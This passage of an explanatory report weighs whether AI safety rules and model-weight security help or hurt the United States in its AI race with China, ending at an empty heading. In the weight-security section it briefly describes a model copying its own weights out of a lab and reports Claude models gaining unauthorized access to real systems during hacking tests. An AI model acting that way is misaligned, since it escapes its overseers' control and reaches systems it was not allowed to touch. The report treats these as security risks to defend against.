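# Arguments that AI safety helps the United States win the race with China

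## The claim and the race it refers to

Opponents of binding AI safety rules in the United States often object that the country must not lose the AI race to China. They argue that mandatory testing and similar rules raise costs and delay releases, so American companies improve their models more slowly, Chinese companies catch up, and China gains the wealth and military power that come with the best AI. In the most urgent version of this argument, even a narrow defeat would be total. *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that "there is no second place".

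Some writers dispute this chain, arguing that safety measures either improve the United States' position or harm it too little to matter. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024), Claudia Wilson concluded that "there is no tradeoff" between AI safety and American primacy. Wilson was then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. A *competitiveness argument for safety* is any argument that AI safety measures help, or at least do not hurt, the United States in its competition with China.

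The weak form of the argument is that safety measures cost too little to change who wins. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares an added cost of 1 or 2 percent per training run with a tenfold American advantage in computing power, and finds the effect so small that "even the sign is uncertain". The strong form is that safety measures give the United States an advantage. The essay argues that defenses that stop a hostile AI from escaping a data center also keep out Chinese spies. It adds that chip tracking would expose smuggling, and that safety measures would encourage people in China who favor caution and reduce the chance of the kind of disaster that makes governments overreact.

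The weak form needs only evidence that the cost is small, while the strong form needs evidence that the measure works as intended, that the benefit goes mainly to the United States, and that the benefit outweighs the cost. Neither form implies the other, since a cheap test might do nothing for American competitiveness and an expensive security program might repay its cost many times over. Writers on the subject often move from one form to the other within a page. Wilson argues that testing is cheap, and then that it will make businesses trust AI more and so use it more, but the second claim could be wrong even if the first is right.

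### What counts as winning, and as safety

"Winning" has at least three meanings in this debate. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) divided it into leading in innovation, turning innovation into economic growth, and fielding superior military technology. Much of the later argument is about foreign customers, so this report uses a slightly broader division: the best models, the widest use of AI in the economy and abroad, and the stronger military. Having the best models means leading in *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Wide use matters most in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper whose goal is for governments and firms around the world to choose American chips, cloud services and models over Chinese ones. Military strength depends on AI that armed forces can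 field and rely on, which may not be the newest.

A single measure can help with one of these and hurt another. Holding back a model with strong hacking abilities keeps it from criminals, but also from paying customers and network defenders. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), an open-source security researcher described a worry that, as Chinese models improve, restricted access to the best American systems could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

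How much each meaning matters depends partly on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If that process is fast, a lead of a few months in models could become decisive. Astral Codex Ten's essay describes Chinese planners as assuming it won't be. In that case, a brilliant model answering questions in a data center may be worth less than an older one at work in factories and drones.

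In this report, "safety" covers the security of models against theft, their reliability, testing for dangerous abilities, and keeping AI under human control. It leaves out bias, copyright and most consumer protection, which raise separate questions about cost and benefit. Theft matters because anyone who copies the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, has the model. Reliability includes resistance to *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. *Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its release. Wilson lists three techniques for this: red-teaming, in which testers play the part of malicious users; human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps someone with a task such as building a bomb; and automated benchmarks.

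### The race at the end of 2026

The American *lead* over China can mean months of model capability, an advantage in compute or a larger share of use, and its size depends heavily on which is measured. The gap is widest in *compute*, the chips and data-center capacity that companies use to train and run AI. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner and puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies held.

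The ownership figure omits smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, neither of which is trivial. Epoch's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is roughly a third of China's total compute. Domestic production cannot yet make up the shortfall. Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because of *export controls*, the American limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad.

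The lead in models is much shorter. According to Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*CAISI*, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, trailed by about eight months (CAISI 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading Chinese models that anyone can download, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

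On July 16, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20. A Chinese model could therefore match American models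 at building web pages and remain well behind at breaking into networks, and the hacking result matters more if winning the race is meant in the military sense.

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look smaller because they measure scores instead of time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the best American and Chinese models differed by 2.7 percent in Stanford's index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. A model that scores a few percent lower can still be several months behind, since the last points on a test may take a long time to gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is advancing faster than the tests that measure it.

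Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute should give a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is mostly shorter, which suggests that Chinese developers make up part of the difference by other means. These include good engineering and *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

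In November 2026 the gap looked likely to widen again. New American limits on Chinese firms' use of overseas data centers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation, were delaying Chinese flagship models, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost all overseas compute. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months.

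China's position is stronger in the use of AI. Its companies specialize in *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download and run, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models. One of those Chinese firms, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are aiming for use across manufacturing, health care, science and government, not for human-level general AI. China also has a large industrial base. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* puts its manufacturing workforce at roughly 105 million, against 13 million in the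 United States, and according to the AI Index, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. But Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Because these results differ so much, some scholars doubt that there is one race to win. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 summary of an article in Foreign Affairs, distinguishes at least five races, including the integration of AI into national security organizations and a "race to the bottom". Other critics reject winning as a goal, in part because of the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes to feel safe make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind.

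### Who makes the arguments

Advocacy groups use competitiveness arguments to win support for rules they want anyway. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require pre-deployment evaluations from the developers of the most powerful models, and it had to answer the China objection to be taken seriously. Commentators such as Alexander defend transparency laws like California's SB 53 and direct concern about China toward chip exports, which he considers far more important to the balance than any safety bill under discussion.

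Security think tanks and strategists tend to consider the competition first and safety second. American Global Strategies says trust will help sell American AI abroad, along with price and scale. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks only a clear American lead will keep AI safe, according to *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a sympathetic opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. His argument is about how a lead affects safety, so it does not support the claim that safety produces a lead.

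AI companies also have commercial interests in the matter. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic urged tighter export controls to extend the American lead and complained of unauthorized distillation by Chinese rivals. Such controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for *pacing*, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping.

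### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: Washington expands its chip controls to close loopholes in the first round, by the chronology in Preface's *Executive Briefing*.
- October 2024: The Center for AI Policy publishes its case that safety testing will not cost the United States the race.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model close to the American frontier.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI.
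- July 2025: President Trump vows that America will win the AI race, a speech that *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes in order to dispute the goal.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which obliges large developers to disclose how they manage safety and protect unreleased model weights.
- December 2025: The Trump administration allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue.
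- July 2026: Kimi K3 upsets estimates that China is six to 12 months behind.
- September 2026: A week before the US and Chinese leaders are due to meet, Kelly, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, ask whether the two countries can agree on guardrails.
- November 2026: New limits on overseas compute and blocks on distillation delay Chinese flagship models.

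## What safety rules would cost the United States

The weak form of the competitiveness argument depends on safety rules costing little. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy estimated that the rule it was campaigning for, mandatory pre-deployment evaluations, would cost less than 0.5 percent of what the developers of the most powerful models spend on training. Wilson calculated soon afterwards that a high-quality set of evaluations would cost about $235,000, which was 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The rule would not burden small companies, because they cannot afford to train such models. The armed forces would not have to wait for the tests, since they can arrange to get models before the public does.

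### Alexander's arithmetic

Scott Alexander's November 2025 essay in Astral Codex Ten covered more rules and much larger sums. It began with the bills then under discussion, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave, to test whether a model can hack infrastructure or help build biological weapons, to tell the government if it can, and not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

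Alexander estimated the cost of one of these duties, the testing. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test publicly available models, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed a company that pays higher salaries would spend $25 million. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. Alexander added perhaps another 1 percent for the outside audits and location-reporting chips he expected to be demanded next. With ten times China's compute and training runs that cost 2 percent more, the United States could still train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best.

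Alexander's rule of thumb that ten times the compute is worth one to two years converts this loss into time. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, a 2 percent loss sets the United States back three to six days, and a 10 percent loss sets it back two to four weeks. Ten rules that each added 10 percent to the cost of a training run would double that cost and set the United States back four to seven months, about the size of the current lead in models.

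The price of a training run is the least certain number here. The Center for AI Policy cited a forecast of $1 billion by 2027, while Alexander assumed at least $25 billion for GPT-6. Testing that costs $25 million is 2.5 percent of a $1 billion run, and the tenfold allowance for delay and complexity raises that to 25 percent, or five to ten weeks. This calculation deliberately combines the two estimates in a pessimistic way, but Alexander's figure is reassuring in large part because he assumed such large budgets.

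### Which layer pays

Alexander divides the race into compute, models and applications. Companies use compute to train models, then build the models into applications, which today include search and may later include factories and weapons. The United States is far ahead in compute and therefore, he argues, in models. China's best chance is in applications, where its industrial base helps and its government can override worries about jobs or intellectual property.

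Rules like SB 53 apply to the development of AI models, the part of the race where the United States is strongest. They impose a roughly fixed cost per model on a few very rich companies, and a school or hospital that uses a model doesn't have to file anything.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, deals with discrimination. As Alexander describes it, any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people must assess every year whether the system discriminates, notify everyone a decision could affect, and give them a way to appeal. The cost grows with the number of users and falls on small businesses and nonprofits, some of which may decide not to use AI at all. A lead in compute does not make up for that. Alexander therefore accepts that regulation could make the United States lose the race, but he expects the damage to come from laws of this kind.

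The division between layers is less clear for a company that has to obey all the laws at once, because legislators do not divide their bills by layer. A model-layer rule can also affect applications indirectly, since any delay to a model's release also delays every business that planned to build on it.

### Chip exports as a yardstick

Alexander recommends that anyone still worried about a 1 percent loss look at chip exports. His figures come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimated how much AI compute each country would add in 2026 if the US government let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its best chip. The table shows the American advantage in new compute. The last column shows that advantage if manufacturers cannot expand production, so that every chip sold to China is one fewer for everyone else.

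| Chinese access to American chips in 2026 | Production can expand | Production is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| Exports banned, smuggling at the 2024 rate | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All American chipmakers sell to China heavily | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

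Alexander compares the 31 in the first row with the 1.7 in the fourth. This is close to the widest contrast available, since the first row assumes perfect enforcement and the fourth assumes very heavy buying with no spare production. Smuggling alone brings the ratio down to 11 or 12. But his point holds for less extreme rows too. By his rule of thumb, a drop from 11.7 to 4.0 would set the United States back six to eleven months if the ratio lasted, compared with a few days for the safety rules.

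Alexander uses the comparison to argue that some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, opposed safety regulation because he said it would help China, while working to loosen controls on chip exports. Some supporters of exports say that scarcity only teaches Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Alexander replies that by this logic the United States should impose rules a hundred times stricter on its own laboratories, and that nobody who makes the argument wants that.

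A Brookings commentary makes a more serious case for selling chips. It holds that looser controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent, because market share abroad then matters more than a temporary lead. Even if Alexander is right about chips, a government could both restrict exports and reject safety rules. The comparison is good evidence about priorities, but a safety rule that causes a three-day delay still needs benefits that justify the delay.

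Since then, the United States has mostly avoided the outcomes in the lower rows of the table. In November 2025, the Trump administration decided not to allow the B30A (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*). It then permitted the older H200, which still has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's best chip, by the figures in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Limited deliveries began only in August 2026 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and Nvidia ended the sales three months later (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026, *No Red Flags*) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have been smuggled into China.

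### Costs outside the budget

The blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he first objects to the measurement. He argues that an estimate of 1 or 2 percent is right only if the evaluators' work doesn't affect anyone else's. In a real organization, builders have to wait for evaluators, answer their questions and plan around them. Krishnan gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than that. He also suspects that compliance work would put off the young researchers whom the labs compete to hire.

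Alexander's 1 percent estimate already includes a tenfold allowance for this kind of friction, so he and Krishnan disagree about whether tenfold is enough. Neither has measured the friction. Alexander relies on remarks from people at the labs, and Krishnan doesn't quantify the strain at Facebook. Krishnan also notes that the big labs already spend heavily on testing and monitoring their models. This supports Alexander's position, because a law that requires what a company already does should add little friction. On hiring, a reader who knows many researchers commented that most of them want to build powerful AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

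Krishnan's second objection is that rules accumulate. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation security after September 11 and the Food and Drug Administration. In each case, he argues, sensible rules created a regulatory apparatus that then grew. On this view, a legislator who votes for a cheap testing rule should consider what it will become in ten years. The warning is fair, but two of his three examples followed disasters, which also fits Alexander's claim that modest rules now could prevent much heavier ones after an accident.

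The third objection concerns timing, and Krishnan sets it out as a decision tree. If AI recursively improves itself and China is close behind, every month matters, so a rule that meaningfully slows American labs would be a disaster, though a small overhead would be harmless. If progress is gradual, the result depends more on whether rules get in the way of applications. Alexander's reassurance therefore holds in some of these cases but not others. Krishnan doubts that AI will improve itself without human intervention and time to adjust, and he thinks most current proposals have not yet done serious harm. He wants people to argue about particular rules instead of being for or against safety regulation.

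The dangerous scenario looks more likely now than when he wrote. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. At double speed, a month's delay loses twice as much progress as before. That delay may still not decide the race. According to another comment on Krishnan's essay, a lab a few months ahead when self-improvement begins is still only a few months ahead, and a rival whose systems improve faster could overtake it unless the leader shuts others out, for instance by buying up the chips.

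### The heavier proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). Testing fees would be minor for companies of that size. The wait for a decision would be a larger burden, and nobody can yet say how long it would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a separate proposal from OpenAI and found that most of what the system would need, including measurement methods and assessment institutions, did not exist.

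Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months in 2023, but that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once regulators had standardized the paperwork. A slow regulator would hurt sales and adoption before it hurt the United States' lead in models, because a developer can use a finished model in its own research while outsiders test it, unless the law forbids it.

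A mandatory waiting period would slow frontier AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

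Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the proposal's effect using a model of how AI speeds up AI research. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are limited because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

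Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. But it is a large delay in the race, at least 20 times the three to six days implied by Alexander's 2 percent. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so a 60-day rule that bound only American companies could use up more than half the lead. Anthropic believes a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States stops chip smuggling and distillation, and the same delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that. These comparisons are rough, since they set a forecast about superintelligence against the measured gap between past models. But Alexander's 1 to 2 percent plainly does not cover a waiting period, and anyone who wants one has to argue that a deliberate slowdown is worth losing several months.

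Amodei's proposal is also relevant to Krishnan's warning that rules accumulate. Alexander expected the next demands to be audits and chip tracking, and a year later Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was asking for a legal limit on the speed of research. However, he asked for it because AI was progressing faster, not because a bureaucracy had slowly grown, and the limit remains a proposal.

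### Whether removing rules would buy a lead

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether a country that removes its safety rules gains a lasting advantage. Abiri calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice". The sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed turns into a lasting lead, rules slow companies enough for their removal to matter, and being first adds more security than deploying AI without safeguards takes away.

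Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing the narrowing gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had more compute and $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that this happened because computation keeps getting cheaper, developers publish much of their work, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

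Percentages like these exaggerate how far Chinese models have caught up, since those models still trailed American ones by several months. American companies kept their lead by continuing to release better models, which suggests that deregulation would give them a one-time gain of days or weeks that rivals could soon match. Recursive self-improvement could change this if an early gain compounds. The small lead is also a problem for supporters of waiting periods, because a four-month wait could use up more than half of a seven-month lead.

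Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. Firms that completed the tests raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they were probably stronger to begin with. A survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation is actually about investors in digital assets. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis. The law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

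Drug approval is the most useful of these cases for AI testing. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period, while the number of approvals rose. Abiri credits clear standards of evidence, fixed deadlines and enough money to meet them. An AI testing law without those things could leave American developers waiting, as Baidu did in 2023.

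## Protecting model weights and research secrets

A safety measure that delays American labs by a few weeks could still leave them further ahead if it prevents them from losing several months of their lead. Security against theft is the clearest candidate. An American company spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars training a model, and gets a file of weights and the know-how to make the next model. If Chinese spies copy the file, the American lead disappears until the company finishes a better model.

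*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explained that weights are an attractive target because a thief who has them needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it. Reproducing the model without them would require the chips, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into it. Running a model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is trivial next to the cost of training one. Theft therefore gets around much of the American advantage in compute, though China would still need a great many chips to offer a stolen model to millions of users.

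### Keeping spies out and models in

People who worry about AI itself want the same security measures for a different reason. A model that pursued its own aims might try to copy its weights to a computer outside the company's control. It would have to move the same terabytes of data through the same network connections as a spy, so limits on outgoing traffic obstruct both. A China hawk and someone who fears runaway AI can support the same security budget without agreeing on which danger is worse.

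Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company must guard against theft of its weights, its own models hacking their way out, and outsiders using AI to hack their way in. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights.

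However, the overlap is only partial, because a model, unlike a spy, already has access that the company gave it and can do harm without moving its weights. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, so the defenses around Anthropic's weights made no difference. Anthropic concluded that its effort to improve security had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. A company that thinks only about theft could easily make the same mistake.

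### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
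| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers; outside experts review security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
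| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when in use for customers; eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for competition with China because protection against states begins at SL4. The loss of productivity also rises sharply at this step. At SL4, a company has to build protections for the most critical points into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since proposed a first version of a standard for data centers at that level.

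The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Some also said the number of people with access to the weights had to be cut to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are a useful common scale, but nobody can say with confidence how much moving from SL3 to SL4 reduces the chance of theft by China.

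### Where the labs stand

The leading labs are not close to being able to stop a determined state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter said that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said the same on the record. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But the company had said in its own August risk report that state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

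Skeptics had predicted roughly this. In 2025, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Anthropic's policy then called for having that protection by the time AI dramatically accelerated AI progress. The post expressed doubt that any company was on schedule. Judging by METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's progress, the acceleration came before the protection was in place.

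Small groups without state backing broke into two American AI companies in 2026. In April, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems and used Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The route stayed open for several weeks, though nobody took weights or customer data. In September, researchers from a small Indian security firm used Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026), which is a sensible way to find weaknesses like the one they exposed.

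AI may also make RAND's categories less reliable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that lone criminals had used Claude to attack many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. If ordinary criminals can attack as capably as a state, SL3 may no longer stop them.

The companies have responded partly by borrowing methods from governments. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its staff. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that foreign governments might pressure employees.

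California's SB 53 requires little of this. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, and companies may redact details that would help an attacker. A developer that described SL3 defenses and maintained them would comply. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that simply gave China the model might never become public. Many developers already published similar frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have. SB 53 mainly adds the risk of a fine if a company breaks its own promises.

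### Theft and distillation by Chinese developers

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have stolen the weights of an American frontier model. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, or arguably two, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral that ended up on the open internet. The lack of a known Chinese case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. National security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

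In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while working with companies in China. Such know-how could help a rival build better infrastructure, but it would not give the rival a finished model.

The evidence of distillation is much stronger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

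NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, names the same three firms, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The firms allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

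The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, a claim that deserves more caution. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Companies that use distillation also need chips, a capable base model and good engineers. Still, the Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents supports the agencies' view, and the delays to Chinese flagship models after American companies blocked distillation suggest that it helped considerably.

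RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes of attack. Even a lab that secures its weights very well can lose some of its advantage to distillation, because the attacker uses the product as a customer would. The three agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers could hurt customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

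### When security is worth the delay

A simple calculation can show how much delay security might justify. It is only an illustration, and the probabilities are invented. Suppose the United States leads by *L* months, security work costs *d* months, and a theft wipes out the whole lead. The probability of theft is *p0* without the extra security and *p1* with it. Security increases the expected lead if

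(*L* − *d*)(1 − *p1*) > *L*(1 − *p0*).

If the United States leads by eight months, and security measures delay it by one month but cut the risk of theft from 50 to 20 percent, its expected lead rises from 4 months to 5.6. Under these assumptions, security would be worth any delay shorter than three months. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Expected lead without extra security | Expected lead with it |
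|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 50 to 20 percent | 4.00 months | 5.60 months |
| Risk falls only from 50 to 45 percent | 4.00 months | 3.85 months |
| Risk is low already and falls from 10 to 2 percent | 7.20 months | 6.86 months |
| Risk falls from 50 to 20 percent, but theft removes only a quarter of the lead | 7.00 months | 6.65 months |

The second row is a problem for the labs because a company that reaches SL3 is better protected against criminals but may be barely safer from Chinese intelligence. With a one-month delay, the risk has to fall below about 43 percent for the added security to be worth it. A half-finished program could therefore slow a company down and bring little benefit in the race with China.

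Anthropic's security drive gives some idea of the effort involved. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Anthropic did not estimate how much this delayed its models, and in August its security still did not aim to stop sophisticated state attackers. The formula also counts the delay only once, although SL4 and SL5 would slow work on every later model too.

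### How much of the lead depends on secrets

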